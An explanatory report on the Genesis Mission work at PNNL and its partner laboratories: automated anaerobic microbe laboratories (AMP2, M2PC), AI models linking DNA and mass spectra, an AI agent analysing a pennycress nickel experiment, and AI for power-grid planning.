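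ModCon's partnership team has tried to help companies join projects faster. It offers a one-page confidentiality agreement for first discussions and standard contracts, one for open science and another for restricted work, with an addendum to protect sensitive data. DOE's local offices no longer have to approve each domestic Genesis agreement at laboratories that adopt a common scope of work. PNNL staff help handle company partnerships for two seed projects, the ones on chemistry code and biology.

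DOE is also working with companies on models that the laboratories can keep. Arcee AI, an American developer, is building Genesis-Science-1 as an open-weight model, so laboratories can download it and run it on their own machines. Argonne National Laboratory's *About Genesis-Science-1* explains that a laboratory may need to keep using the same version for years, which is difficult when a company controls access. Arcee will train the model on reconstructed research jobs, including old code, conflicting logs and failed runs. Scientists will judge the model's results, and people will approve decisions about safety, security, publication and the use of resources.

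Some companies in the consortium work with PNNL, but membership does not show that a company does. Microsoft has a materials partnership with the laboratory and expects it to grow under the Genesis Mission. Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, supplies automation for PNNL's microbe laboratories. Anthropic's link is less direct. PNNL helped to lead a release written for Anthropic's software, but that alone does not make the company a research partner.

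## The automated microbe laboratories at Richland

Scientists can now read a microbe's genes quickly and cheaply, but measuring its phenotype, such as how fast it grows, what it feeds on and what it produces, is still slow. Someone has to grow the microbe, and the results change with temperature, acidity and nutrients. PNNL has one automated laboratory for this work, the Anaerobic Microbial Phenotyping Platform (AMP2), and began building a much larger one, the Microbial Molecular Phenotyping Capability (M2PC), in October 2026.

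Both belong to EMSL, which hundreds of researchers from around the world use each year. Researchers submit proposals to compete for time on its instruments. Those selected to use M2PC will not have to pay, according to *New facility at Washington national lab will give researchers free access* (Stiffler, 2026).

### Why phenotypes lag behind genes

The number of possible experiments grows very quickly with the number of ingredients being tested. A scientist who wants to know which of the 20 standard amino acids a bacterium needs in its food can include or leave out each one. That gives more than a million combinations, according to a ScienceBlog article on BacterAI, a University of Michigan system that plans such experiments. At 300 tests a day, trying them all would take nearly ten years for just one species at one temperature.

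BacterAI avoided most of those tests by using each day's results to choose the next morning's batch. It ran hundreds of tests a day, and within nine days its predictions were right 90% of the time.

Anaerobic microbes, which live without oxygen, are harder to study by hand. Oxygen stops many from growing and kills others, so researchers usually handle them in a sealed chamber, using gloves fixed to its wall. Everything enters and leaves through an airlock. If the next instrument is in another room, researchers have to move the sample there without exposing it to air.

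The difficulty of growing many microbes has misled scientists about which ones matter. In *The Anaerobe Lab*, Roberto (2026) recalls studying molecular genetics in the 1970s and believing that *E. coli* was the main bacterium in the human gut because it was so easy to grow. At a conference in 2004, Roberto learned that *E. coli* makes up a tiny fraction of gut bacteria and that the overwhelming majority are anaerobes. Researchers had discovered this with methods that identify microbes without growing them, but they still need to grow individual strains to find out what each one does.

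EMSL's *Revolutionizing the American Bioeconomy Through AMP2* (2025) attributes the gap in knowledge to too few experiments, awkward laboratory procedures and weak predictive models. The first two problems contribute to the third, since a model of microbial behaviour needs a lot of consistent data. DOE is interested in anaerobes because they could help make fuels and chemicals or extract metals from rock.

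### AMP2

AMP2 occupies an 1,800-square-foot (about 170-square-metre) laboratory inside EMSL. Energy Secretary Chris Wright commissioned it on 4 December 2025, and it began work in January 2026. PNNL's scientists believe it is the world's largest system of its kind, according to Rickey's *Department of Energy, PNNL Partner to Power the Nation's Bioeconomy*.

Its 18 instruments sit inside modular chambers that keep oxygen out. Robotic arms move samples between instruments along a track, so a culture can go from incubator to measurement without leaving the oxygen-free space. The equipment is arranged in rows of "pods", each used for a specific task, such as growing or testing microbes.

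Boston-based Ginkgo Bioworks built AMP2 to EMSL's specifications after winning a competition for the work. Ginkgo Bioworks' *Accelerating Microbial Research for the Bioeconomy with the Environmental Molecular Sciences Laboratory* (2025) values the contract, which covers construction and installation, at $4.66 million. Scientists can operate the system remotely.

### One sample's route through the laboratory

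EMSL's *Anaerobic Microbial Phenotyping Platform (AMP2)* lists the steps the instruments can perform. A team might use them to find which conditions make an anaerobic bacterium produce the most of a useful acid.

If the team wants to alter the bacterium first, AMP2 can give the cells a short electric pulse that opens their membranes to new DNA. A liquid-handling robot then fills each small well of a plastic plate with a slightly different mixture of nutrients. An arm carries the plate to an incubator, which holds up to 14 deep-well plates. If each plate has 96 wells, a common format, the incubator could grow 1,344 cultures at once.

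When the cultures are ready, an arm takes the plate to the measuring instruments. One shines light through each well to estimate the number of cells, since more cells usually let less light through. A flow cytometer sends cells past a laser one at a time to count them and compare their properties. A centrifuge can spin the cells out of the liquid so that a liquid chromatograph can separate the remaining chemicals and measure the acid. The robot can also pick out the best wells and start new cultures from them.

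Software tracks the sample throughout and sends the results to EMSL's database. A growth rate is of little use to another laboratory without the strain's origin, what it was fed and the conditions in the incubator. EMSL therefore worked with outside researchers on a standard format for recording these details, according to its *Integrated Data Models*. The format should let scientists look up, for instance, the temperatures at which all the samples with a certain trait grew. EMSL planned to finish the format in September 2026, eight months after AMP2 started, so staff may have to reorganise some of the early data.

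The last step is to choose the next experiment. If the bacterium made the most acid in the warmest wells, the next plate should probably include warmer ones. In an interview for *AI takes center stage in PNNL's new biotech lab* (Visick, 2025), Douglas Mans, who heads Earth and biological sciences at PNNL, described how AI could make this choice. The AI would send the software a command to take a plate out of the incubator and test it, then use the data to adjust the temperature, acidity or other conditions.

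### Automation and autonomy

AMP2 prepares samples, moves them between stations and times their incubation, work that people used to do by hand. PNNL wants AI agents from the OPAL project to choose the experiments as well, which would make the laboratory autonomous.

Mans said that scientists could use AMP2 in three ways:

- People design the experiment and the robots carry it out.
- AI proposes changes, but a person has to approve them.
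- AI works on a problem by itself until it reaches a limit that people have set.

Only the third is full autonomy. PNNL and EMSL describe AMP2 in ways that can blur the difference. EMSL's flyer from late 2025 presents AI agents as already guiding the experiments, although AMP2 had not yet started operating. PNNL's *Orchestrated Platform for Autonomous Laboratories (OPAL)* page calls AMP2 "fully automated" but says the team is evaluating how AI-driven workflows could help design microbial processes. "Autonomous-capable", the term PNNL used at the commissioning, is the most accurate description.

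People still decide which questions to study and what counts as a good result. Automation engineers run and maintain the equipment, and PNNL says they will stay "in the loop at all times" even when AI chooses the experiments. Wright predicted that the technology would create jobs at PNNL, which had recently cut staff, but did not say how many.

PNNL has published more detailed figures for a separate system, a liquid-handling robot made by the company Tecan. Bram Stone, a microbiologist, and Joonhoon Kim, a computational scientist, adapted BacterAI for it. The original software tested only whether an ingredient was present or absent, while their version also varies the amount. PNNL (2026) describes the cycle they were planning in March:

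1. Stone gives the AI 13 variables. It simulates thousands of possible experiments and picks 300.
2. The robot prepares 12 plates of 96 wells. Each plate holds 25 experiments, with three copies of each, and the remaining wells are for controls.
3. The plates incubate for two days, and the system measures the results.
4. Stone feeds the data back to the AI, which takes 18 minutes to suggest the next 300 experiments.

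PNNL expects this to allow about 900 experiments a week. It cites earlier research suggesting that 10,000 to 20,000 are enough to represent how a microbe behaves in a given system, so one microbe would take roughly 11 to 22 weeks. The AI's 18 minutes are less than 1% of each cycle, and nearly all the rest is waiting for the cultures to grow, so faster AI would save almost no time. The team could save much more by running more plates at once, or by choosing experiments better so that it needs fewer.

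This was not yet an autonomous laboratory either, since Stone still had to pass the results to the AI and the team had yet to connect its software to the robot. AI has already directed experiments elsewhere. Ginkgo Bioworks' *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, working with an automated laboratory, cut the cost of making a gram of protein by 40% compared with the best existing method. That process uses the contents of cells instead of living cells, so it avoids the wait for microbes to grow that makes slow-growing anaerobes a harder test.

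### AMP2's first results

PNNL reported a first finding in April 2026. In its first two months, AMP2 "identified key biological pathways to optimize critical mineral recovery", according to PNNL's *Decoding the Language of Plants and Microbes Using AI* (2026). A biological pathway is a chain of chemical reactions inside a cell, and some microbes use such reactions to free metals from rock. Scientists who know which pathways matter can try to strengthen them or find the conditions in which they work best.

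The announcement does not give the number of experiments, the pathways, the amount of metal recovered or the name of the microbe that AMP2 studied. PNNL mentions the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas putida* just before the result, but that species normally needs oxygen, so it would be an odd choice for an oxygen-free laboratory. It is also unclear whether AI chose any of the experiments.

The result is good evidence that AMP2 produced usable data soon after it opened, but it does not show how much time the system saves. Mans has said that AMP2 can do in days what might otherwise take weeks, months or years. PNNL could test that claim by running the same experiments by hand and on AMP2, then publishing the time, cost and error rate of each.

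EMSL reserved AMP2 for Genesis Mission projects until the end of September 2026. It planned to accept proposals from other researchers in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October. Their work could test the system more independently.

### M2PC

AMP2 is a prototype for M2PC, a new wing of EMSL that will contain more than 100 connected instruments.

| | AMP2 | M2PC |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 1,800 square feet | 30,800 square feet |
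| Instruments | 18 | More than 100 |
| Robots | 14 | 97 |
| Microbes | Those that live without oxygen | A wider range, including communities of microbes and species that use light |
| Ginkgo's contract | $4.66 million | Up to $47 million |
| Status in December 2026 | Working since January 2026 | Under construction |

SynBioBeta's figures for robots probably refer to Ginkgo's automation carts, since Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) also expects to install 97 of those in M2PC by 2030. The carts are modular, so EMSL can rearrange them or add instruments as its research changes. Ginkgo's software will interleave experiments, for example using a measuring instrument for one team while another team's cultures grow.

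EMSL wants M2PC to identify what microbes do as quickly, and on as large a scale, as modern machines sequence genes. It expects automation to shorten experiments from years to "months or even weeks". Robots cannot make slow-growing microbes divide faster, so most of the time saved would have to come from running many cultures at once, running overnight and wasting fewer experiments.

The idea is much older than the Genesis Mission. Mans brought the concept of a large autonomous laboratory to EMSL when he became its director in 2019. Two years later, *EMSL Science Drivers and Scope Workshop* (Baker and Mans, 2021) set out plans for M2PC by name. DOE's Office of Science approved M2PC in fiscal 2024, more than a year before Trump's executive order. AMP2 also predates the order. EMSL held a workshop on how to use it in May 2025, and Ginkgo announced its contract that July. EMSL now calls M2PC,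 the larger facility, a "flagship component of the Genesis Mission" on its *Microbial Molecular Phenotyping Capability (M2PC)* page. The Mission gave both laboratories a new role and brought AMP2 its first users.

The stated size of the planned building has shrunk since 2024. The Department of Energy's *RFP for PNNL Microbial Molecular Phenotyping Capability (M2PC) Facility Design/Build Construction*, a call for bids that opened in December 2024, asked for at least 34,500 square feet. PNNL gave the size as 32,000 square feet in December 2025, and EMSL now gives 30,800, about 11% less than the original minimum. Neither has explained the change, which could reflect a revised design or a different way of measuring the space. The planned number of instruments, more than 100, has not changed since 2025.

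The stated opening date has also changed. In 2025 PNNL expected M2PC to be ready for users "by 2030". DOE, PNNL and EMSL leaders broke ground on 20 October 2026, and EMSL now plans to open the building to users in fiscal 2029 (October 2028 to September 2029). The new date is more precise but consistent with the earlier one, so the schedule itself may not have changed.

Ginkgo won the M2PC work in a second competition. Its four-year contract, worth up to $47 million, is to help design, build and integrate the automated platform (Ginkgo Bioworks, 2025). Visick reported that the money was for building the facility itself, but DOE sought separate bids for the building, so $47 million is not the full cost of M2PC. EMSL dates the M2PC contracts to November 2025. If Ginkgo's contract began then, it will end in November 2029, shortly after the fiscal year in which EMSL plans to admit its first users.

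## OPAL and AI models that translate between kinds of biological data

PNNL and its three partners in the OPAL network are building AI models through a companion project, Foundational AI Models for Optimizing and Understanding Biological Systems (FAMOUS). The models are meant to help laboratories that measure microbes quickly to interpret the network's data and choose the next experiment.

### Who does what in OPAL

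The DOE Office of Science's award list, *HR1 FY2025 AI investments*, includes a separate lead investigator for each of the four laboratories. Douglas Mans leads PNNL's part, and Rick Stevens, the director of ModCon, leads Argonne's.

| Laboratory | Main subject | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Argonne | Proteins | AI that designs new proteins, and robots to make and test them |
| Berkeley Lab | Genes | Models that link a microbe's genes to what they do |
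| Oak Ridge | Plants | An automated greenhouse that photographs plants day and night |
| PNNL | Microbes | AMP2, and instruments that identify the proteins and other molecules in cells |

PNNL and Berkeley Lab lead the microbial work together. The four laboratories are concentrating on making more useful products with microbes and recovering critical minerals. PNNL names two promising organisms for recovering minerals. Field pennycress, a cover crop that produces oil, draws nickel out of the soil, and the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas putida* may be able to free rare earth metals from rock.

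Biologists usually work in a design-build-test-learn cycle, in which they design a change to an organism, make it, measure the effect and use the result in the next design. OPAL would spread this cycle over four sites. Suppose PNNL found that the microbes best at releasing a metal all made a lot of one protein. Berkeley Lab could trace the protein to a gene and look for related genes in other species. Argonne could then design a version that holds the metal more tightly, and PNNL could grow microbes that make it. Oak Ridge might add those microbes to the soil around pennycress and measure how much metal the plants took up. If the plants did badly, Argonne could change the protein again.

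Chris Oehmen, a technical lead for the project at PNNL, expects this kind of exchange to work in both directions because microbes and plants can improve each other. According to Argonne's *Orchestrated Platform for Autonomous Laboratories*, the sites will share data in real time. Argonne also plans to use humanoid robots for delicate jobs such as copying genes and purifying proteins. Berkeley Lab lists planned collaborations with TeselaGen, a biotechnology software company, and FutureHouse, a non-profit that develops AI agents for science.

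### The models in FAMOUS

In FAMOUS, one of ModCon's seed projects, PNNL is building two language models, one for mass spectra and one for metagenomes. Mass spectra are measurements of the masses of molecules, and they help scientists identify the proteins and other chemicals in a cell. A metagenome is the DNA of all the organisms in a sample, such as a spoonful of soil. Scientists sequence this DNA together, without separating the species.

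DNA shows what a microbe is able to make, while a mass spectrum gives evidence of what it has made under particular conditions. A bacterium may carry a gene for a useful protein but rarely make that protein.

Berkeley Lab is working on models that connect genes to their functions, and Argonne is working on models that connect genes and proteins to protein structure. The partners intend to train their models together. Oehmen wants a scientist to be able to ask a question "in the language of a mass spectrometer" and get an answer "in the language of genes". Eventually, AI agents would use the combined models to run experiments, a role that PNNL compares to a central nervous system.

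### Turning DNA and spectra into tokens

A language model works with tokens, which are small units of data that it converts into lists of numbers. In English text, a token is usually a word or part of one. DNA is also a string of letters (A, C, G and T), so it is fairly easy to divide up. *Large Language Models Meet Virtual Cell* (2025), a survey of AI models in cell biology, describes two methods:

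- **Fixed lengths.** The software cuts the DNA into pieces of *k* letters, called k-mers. With *k* = 3 and overlapping pieces, ATGGCA becomes ATG, TGG, GGC and GCA. There are 4 to the power of *k* possible tokens, which comes to 64 for three letters and 4,096 for six.
- **Byte pair encoding.** The software starts with single letters and repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair into a new token. A sequence that turns up often, such as part of a widely shared gene, may end up as one token.

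*METAGENE-1* (2025), a metagenome model for monitoring pandemics, uses byte pair encoding. Its developers derived a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens from a 2-billion-letter sample of wastewater DNA. PNNL does not appear to have published which tokenization method its own DNA model uses.

A mass spectrum is harder to divide up because it is a list of peaks. A peak's position gives a fragment's mass divided by its electric charge, and its height reflects how much of the fragment the instrument detected. To study a protein, scientists usually cut it into short chains of amino acids called peptides, then break these into fragments inside the instrument. The gaps between peaks can reveal the order of the amino acids.

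For example, a spectrum might have peaks at 300.10, 371.14 and 428.16, all from fragments with a single charge. The first gap is 71.04, which matches the amino acid alanine, and the second is 57.02, which matches glycine. If each fragment has one more amino acid than the last, this stretch of the peptide contains alanine followed by glycine. Real spectra are messier, with some peaks missing and others caused by contamination.

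One way to turn these peaks into tokens is to sort them into bins. With bins 0.1 units wide, the peak at 371.14 would go into the bin from 371.1 to 371.2, and the bin's number would be its token. This method is simple but loses precision. The amino acids lysine and glutamine differ by less than 0.04 units, so bins this wide could often fail to distinguish them. Alternatively, a small neural network can turn each peak's exact position and height directly into a list of numbers. The virtual cell survey describes the same choice for gene activity data, which are also continuous measurements.

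The hyperspectral cameras that photograph plants at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) record hundreds of colours instead of the usual three, and processing them all at once takes a lot of memory. ORNL's *Scientists empower an AI foundation model to accelerate plant research* describes a method that splits the colours among many processors, which each turn their share into tokens and then merge the results in stages. It used up to 75% less memory than standard methods and more than doubled the processing speed. The team presented the method in November 2025, and ORNL says its plant model will play a key role in OPAL.

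### How the models learn and connect

Developers commonly train a model by hiding some tokens and having it predict them. The software compares each prediction with the hidden token and adjusts the model slightly to reduce the error. After a very large number of attempts, a DNA model can learn patterns, such as those that tend to come before a gene. The data doesn't need labels, so this method works well for metagenomes full of unknown species.

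A spectrum model can learn in the same way, by predicting hidden peaks. It can also learn to translate a spectrum into the peptide's sequence of amino acids. *Foundation model for mass spectrometry proteomics* (2025), by a team outside PNNL, uses this second approach, which requires spectra that scientists have already matched to the correct peptides.

At this stage, the DNA model and the spectrum model represent their data in unrelated ways. Joint training connects them using matched pairs of data, such as the spectrum of a protein and the gene that encodes it. A common technique is contrastive learning, in which each model turns its half of the pair into a point in a shared mathematical space. Training moves matching points closer together and pushes mismatched ones apart. PNNL says it will "cross train" the models, but it has not specified the technique.

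With a working system of this kind, a scientist might investigate a culture that has suddenly started to produce more acid:

1. The mass spectrometer records spectra from the culture, and software picks out those that were absent before the change.
2. The spectrum model turns each of them into a point in the shared space.
3. The system finds the genes whose points are closest.
4. A model that links genes to functions suggests what those genes do.
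5. An AI agent proposes a test, such as switching off the most likely gene to see whether the extra acid disappears.

The system can find a likely gene even when its exact sequence is unknown. The amino acids leucine and isoleucine have the same mass, so an ordinary spectrum does not distinguish them. DNA also has several three-letter codes for most amino acids, including four for glycine.

Scientists can already trace a spectrum to a gene by comparing the spectrum with a database of known proteins. This works well for organisms with good genetic records, so the FAMOUS models would be most valuable for proteins that are missing from the databases. Soil contains many of these because it is full of microbes that nobody has grown in a lab.

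General-purpose AI also does worst on unfamiliar molecules. *LLMs Depend on Specialist Tools for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in MS/MS Structural Elucidation* (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 5 on spectra of small molecules, without specialist software. The model identified 27% of the molecules overall, including 52% of the kinds of compound likely to have been in its training data but only 2% of the others. The test did not cover proteins or PNNL's models, but it supports PNNL's decision to build specialist models. It also suggests that the laboratory should report their accuracy on unfamiliar molecules separately, since an average could hide a similar drop.

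PNNL and its partners do not appear to have published test results for the FAMOUS models as of December 2026. PNNL does not discuss possible misuse of the models, such as designing a harmful organism, in its descriptions of OPAL and FAMOUS.

### Scarce and inconsistent data

Paramvir Dehal, a computational scientist at Berkeley Lab who leads work across OPAL, says problems with data have slowed the progress of AI in biology. There are fewer datasets on genomes, proteins and metabolism than texts for an ordinary language model, and the datasets vary widely and follow different layouts. For example, one laboratory may record growth as a rate per hour and another as the cloudiness of the liquid after a day, and a model cannot combine the two without more information.

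Even data from a single type of instrument can be hard to use. *mzPeak* (2026), a journal article PNNL lists among its publications, proposes a new file format for mass spectrometry because existing open formats produce very large files that are poorly suited to modern instruments.

The OPAL team plans to use automated laboratories to produce what Berkeley Lab calls the largest and most precise biological datasets ever assembled, and to combine them with decades of older results from the national laboratories and industry. PNNL is also developing AI agents that convert raw data into a form other agents can use. Oehmen considers finding data in the right format "one of the most underappreciated and difficult tasks" in training AI for biology.

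The new experiments are probably the better solution, because an agent can rename columns and convert units but can't recover details that nobody wrote down. The robots' data will also have gaps, because they will cover only organisms that grow in the robots' plates and conditions that someone chose to test. A model trained mainly on AMP2's results could accurately predict growth in a small plastic well but still be wrong about growth in a field or an industrial tank.

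### A microbe that grows fast and stays robust

Oehmen explains the benefit of combining data with the example of a microbe that has to grow quickly. A scientist working alone might look only for the conditions for the fastest growth. Using an AI agent with access to more data, the scientist could also ask for conditions that are "very, very stable", so that a small disturbance does not ruin the culture.

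The invented numbers below show why this matters. Conditions A and B are two recipes for growing the same microbe, each with its own target temperature. At a steady growth rate *r*, the number of cells multiplies by e^(*rt*) in *t* hours.

| Invented example | Condition A | Condition B |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate at the target temperature, per hour | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Growth rate 1 °C above or below the target, per hour | 0.20 | 0.47 |
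| Growth in 10 hours, always on target | 403 times | 148 times |
| Growth in 10 hours, off target for 5 of them | 55 times | 128 times |

Condition A clearly outperforms condition B in a good laboratory incubator. But in a large tank that is 1 °C off target half the time, B produces more than twice as many cells as A. On these figures, A is the better choice only if the tank stays on target more than about 73% of the time.

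The scientist still has to tell the agent what "robust" means. An agent that maximises average growth would choose A for a tank that is on target 80% of the time. If a failed batch is very expensive, comparing the worst cases may make more sense. After ten hours entirely off target, A would have grown only 7-fold and B 110-fold.

Checking for robustness also takes many more experiments. Testing one recipe with 13 variables takes a single experiment, but raising and lowering each variable in turn adds 26 more. A model that could predict some of those results from existing data would save a lot of work.

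PNNL is already studying the limits of microbial growth in its separate, internally funded Predictive Phenomics Initiative. Bram Stone and Joonhoon Kim's version of BacterAI simulates small increases in an ingredient until it predicts that the microbes will stop growing, and the team then tests recipes near that point in the laboratory. PNNL gives the example of a *P. putida* strain that dies if exposed to too much nitrogen. A recipe just below the lethal level might give excellent growth but would be risky to use in a factory.

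Jeff Czajka, a bioprocess scientist at PNNL, is working on the same problem at a larger scale. He grows the yeast *Yarrowia lipolytica*, which can make oils and biofuels, in two-litre tanks and varies the conditions to learn how to keep it productive in industrial tanks. Stone and Kim plan to give their AI Czajka's data on acidity, temperature, oxygen and nitrogen, then compare the AI's small-scale experiments with the results from the tanks. This could show whether a recipe that seems robust in a plastic well remains so in a tank.

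### Written procedures and a soil bacterium

Two smaller PNNL projects work on steps that OPAL also needs. In *AI Agents for Automated Phenotyping Platforms*, PNNL is using large language models to turn written laboratory procedures into robot workflows. Kimberly DeSousa is the principal investigator, according to DOE's award list.

A laboratory procedure written for people leaves out many details. A microbiologist can follow "Grow overnight, dilute and measure", but a robot needs the temperature, the number of hours, the volume of liquid and the position of each plate. A language model can suggest these details, but it may suggest a setting that the equipment does not have.

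*Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (2026) therefore recommends putting a rule-based step between the language model and the machines. The model might fill in a form with the action "incubate", a temperature of 30 °C and a time of 16 hours. Ordinary software would then check that the incubator can reach that temperature, and produce the command only if it can. The same form always gives the same command, which is not true of a language model's free text.

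Outside PNNL, Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz (2026), in *From Prompts to Protocols*, tested an AI agent in three simulated laboratories, one each for chemistry, biology and materials science. The agent produced a successful protocol on the first attempt 97% of the time and cut the number of user actions in the software by about a factor of ten. Real laboratories add problems such as spilled liquid and misaligned plates. A protocol can also run without errors but test the wrong thing, for instance if the agent takes "overnight" to mean eight hours when the person who wrote the instructions meant sixteen.

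Jay Bardhan leads the other project, which uses AI and automated experiments to connect genes to traits in what PNNL calls "an important soil bacterium". PNNL does not name the species in its summary, but *P. putida* is a likely candidate because the laboratory uses it in related work. Biologists often study such connections by switching off one gene at a time and growing each altered strain under many conditions. If a strain fails to grow only on a certain food, the disabled gene probably helps the microbe digest that food.

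Some traits can't be explained by single genes. Two genes may do the same job, so switching off either one alone has no visible effect. Testing every pair takes far more experiments than testing each gene, because a bacterium with 5,000 genes has about 12.5 million pairs. PNNL wants to use the results to improve models that predict traits from genes, which could help researchers choose which pairs to test. It has not reported results from either project.

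### The nickel experiment at Oak Ridge

The most detailed published result from OPAL comes from a 40-day experiment at Oak Ridge on how 360 pennycress plants responded to nickel doses of up to 500 milligrams per kilogram (Rosendo, Souza and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring the Genesis Platform Capabilities to Accelerate Scientific Discovery in OPAL*).

The plants grew in the Advanced Plant Phenotyping Laboratory, where a conveyor about 210 metres long carries trays past five camera stations. Every hour, software sent the new images to Frontier, one of Oak Ridge's supercomputers. An AI model separated each plant from its background, and other software calculated traits such as height and leaf area. Biologists could ask an AI agent about the results in ordinary language. The agent wrote and ran the code for each analysis and returned the code with the answer so the biologists could check it.

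On 3 May 2026, a biologist asked the agent to find plants whose leaf area had dropped by more than 30% between measurements that day. It found five and suggested that the watering had failed. Technicians watered the plants, and by 11.15 the next morning four had recovered but the fifth was still declining. Under the old method, scientists would have seen the data only after the experiment ended. The biologist had told the agent what pattern to look for, so the example shows a person using AI to spot a problem quickly.

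Answering most questions about stored data took three to ten seconds. Analysing new images of eight plants took about five minutes, or up to two hours when the supercomputer was busy. As in PNNL's work with bacteria, the AI accounted for little of the delay.

The older method took a scientist about 12 hours per experiment and covered only some traits. Rosendo and colleagues estimate that the new system cuts the analysis time by a factor of about 600 and extracts about 100 times as many traits. A separate ORNL summary, *Transforming biodesign for the nation's energy and security*, gives a reduction from 168 hours to less than a minute. Since 168 hours is exactly one week, that figure may include nights and other time when nobody was working, so the 12-hour baseline, which counts a scientist's working time, is easier to interpret. Neither figure applies to the whole experiment, because the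 plants still needed 40 days.

The biologists involved expect the system to at least double their productivity in experiments where analysis is the main delay. If correct, this forecast would meet DOE's ten-year goal in one narrow area. The paper gives no error rate for the plant measurements or the agent's conclusions.

Some of the published answers show why an error rate would be useful. In a sample conversation, the agent listed the five plants with the largest leaves. The top plant, which had received a moderate dose of nickel, measured 110.23 square millimetres, and the agent described this as "well above" the plants that had received none. Two of those untreated plants were on the same list at 108.26 and 107.22, less than 3% smaller. The agent then recommended two plant varieties as promising for breeding, each based on a single plant in the list. In another answer, it gave what appears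 to be the name of a variety when asked for the traits of the best plants.

These mistakes are easy to catch because the agent printed the numbers beside its interpretation. OPAL's eventual goal is for another agent to use the interpretation to choose the next experiment without a person reading it, and mistakes like these would matter more then. The system does keep a record of the data, code and model behind each result, and this added less than 1% to the running time.

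All eight authors work at Oak Ridge, and they list use across several DOE laboratories as future work. The experiment therefore tested one laboratory's part of OPAL and did not include the exchange of results between plant and microbe researchers that the network is meant to enable.

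## AI for planning and operating the US power grid

PNNL is one of nine national laboratories developing an AI model for power grid operators and planners as part of the Genesis Mission. Operators have to keep generation matched to demand from moment to moment because a grid stores little of the electricity it carries. Planners decide what to build years ahead.

### What operators and planners decide

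Grid operators choose which power stations run, how much each one produces and what to do when a line fails. Many also run wholesale electricity markets, which have fixed deadlines. PNNL quotes Marcelo Elizondo of its grid team as saying that operators reviewing market data can have "as little as three hours to make important decisions". He hopes AI can help with such tasks and pick out information relevant to reliability.

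Operators also have to prepare for breakdowns. In contingency analysis, software removes one component, such as a line or a generator, from a model of the grid and checks whether the rest would still work. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which covers 15 states and Manitoba, checks about 10,000 possible failures every few minutes, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *From Vision to Reality*. Large storms need a more complex analysis because they can knock out several components at once (Medeiros Coad, 2026, *Genesis Mission's AI-Driven Research To Strengthen US Grid, Supply Chains*).

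Planners ask similar questions about the future grid when they decide where to build lines and whether the system can take a new wind farm or data centre. Projects totalling about 2.6 terawatts, nearly double the capacity installed in the US today, are waiting to connect.

PNNL and the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) worked on such questions for several years in the National Transmission Planning Study, which was meant to help plan the country's future grid. According to the study, planners have traditionally examined fairly few snapshots, such as a single hour of very high demand. Wind, solar power and trade between regions make the hours between those snapshots harder to predict, so planners will increasingly need to examine thousands or millions of cases in time order. A year has 8,760 hours, so a hundred possible versions of that year make 876,000 cases.

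### The power-flow equation

For each case, software has to work out the voltage at every node of the grid and the power on every line. A node, which engineers call a bus, is a point where lines, generators or customers connect. At node *k*, power has to balance:

*P*ₖ = *V*ₖ Σₘ *V*ₘ [*G*ₖₘ cos(*θ*ₖ − *θ*ₘ) + *B*ₖₘ sin(*θ*ₖ − *θ*ₘ)]

- *P*ₖ is the power generated at node *k* minus the power used there.
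- *V*ₖ and *V*ₘ are the sizes of the voltages at nodes *k* and *m*.
- *θ*ₖ and *θ*ₘ are the voltage angles. The voltage in an alternating-current (AC) grid rises and falls many times a second, and the angle measures how far each node is ahead of or behind a reference point.
- *G*ₖₘ and *B*ₖₘ describe the electrical connection between the two nodes. Both are zero if no line joins them.
- Σₘ means that the software adds up the terms for every node *m*, including *k* itself.

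In other words, the power that enters the grid at a node must leave along the lines connected to that node. A second equation of the same form covers reactive power, which moves back and forth without doing useful work but helps maintain the voltage.

The equations multiply the unknown voltages together and contain sines and cosines of the angles, so no simple formula gives the answer. Each node also depends on its neighbours, so the software has to solve all the equations together, and a grid with 10,000 nodes can have nearly 20,000 of them. The standard method, Newton–Raphson, starts with a guess, measures how far each node is from balance, calculates a correction for the whole grid and repeats until almost no error remains.

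A computer can solve these equations quickly once. The delay comes from having to solve them again for every failed line, because each failure changes some of the *G* and *B* values. *Foundation Models for the Electric Power Grid* (Hamann, Gjorgiev and colleagues, 2024) puts the time for single-failure analysis on the grid of western North America at about five minutes per scenario.

Engineers often save time with the "DC" approximation, which makes the equations much easier to solve by assuming normal voltages and small differences in angle. The results leave out voltage magnitudes and reactive power, and they become less accurate when the grid is under stress. For example, a hypothetical line with no losses might carry at most 1,000 megawatts (MW) at normal voltage. With an angle difference of 30 degrees, the full equation gives a flow of 500 MW and the approximation gives 524 MW. If the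 voltages at both ends drop by 5% while the angles stay the same, the full equation gives 451 MW. The approximation still gives 524 MW, which is 16% too high.

### Fifty million pairs of failures

Suppose a grid has 10,000 components and each case takes one second, a figure chosen purely for illustration. Checking every single failure would take 2 hours and 47 minutes, just inside Elizondo's three hours. But two components can also fail together, and the number of possible pairs is

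10,000 × 9,999 ÷ 2 = 49,995,000

Checking all 50 million cases would take about 579 days at one second per case, or about 72 minutes at one billion cases a day.

The gap is smaller in practice. If MISO's "every few minutes" means every five minutes, MISO would get through the same number of cases in about 17 days at its current rate. The cases are also independent, so an operator could divide them among more computers.

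The same grid has about 167 billion possible groups of three failures, so checking them all would take about 167 days even at a billion cases a day. All of these figures are for a single pattern of supply and demand. People would still have to decide which cases to check.

### The GridAI project

PNNL's project, "AI for Planning and Operation of the U.S. Power Grid", is one of ModCon's seed projects. The Department of Energy (2026) lists it as GridAI. Ben Kroposki of NLR leads the team, with Argonne and Oak Ridge as co-leads. Elizondo and Xiaoli Duan are the PNNL contacts.

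The laboratories plan to prepare more than 200 terabytes of grid data and release a large "physics-informed" foundation model, according to PNNL. Developers usually train such a model by penalising it for breaking physical laws as well as for wrong answers. For example, if the model predicts that 100 MW flows into a node where no customer uses power, but only 90 MW flows out, the missing 10 MW counts as an error.

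The training data will include readings from grid control systems, records of past emergencies and the results of stress tests. Some of it is public and some belongs to companies.

NLR's page *Super Intelligence for the Power Grid* describes how utilities could adapt such a model to forecast demand, spot failing equipment or estimate the condition of the grid. Fast surrogate models could also screen thousands of cases so that a detailed simulator runs only the worrying ones.

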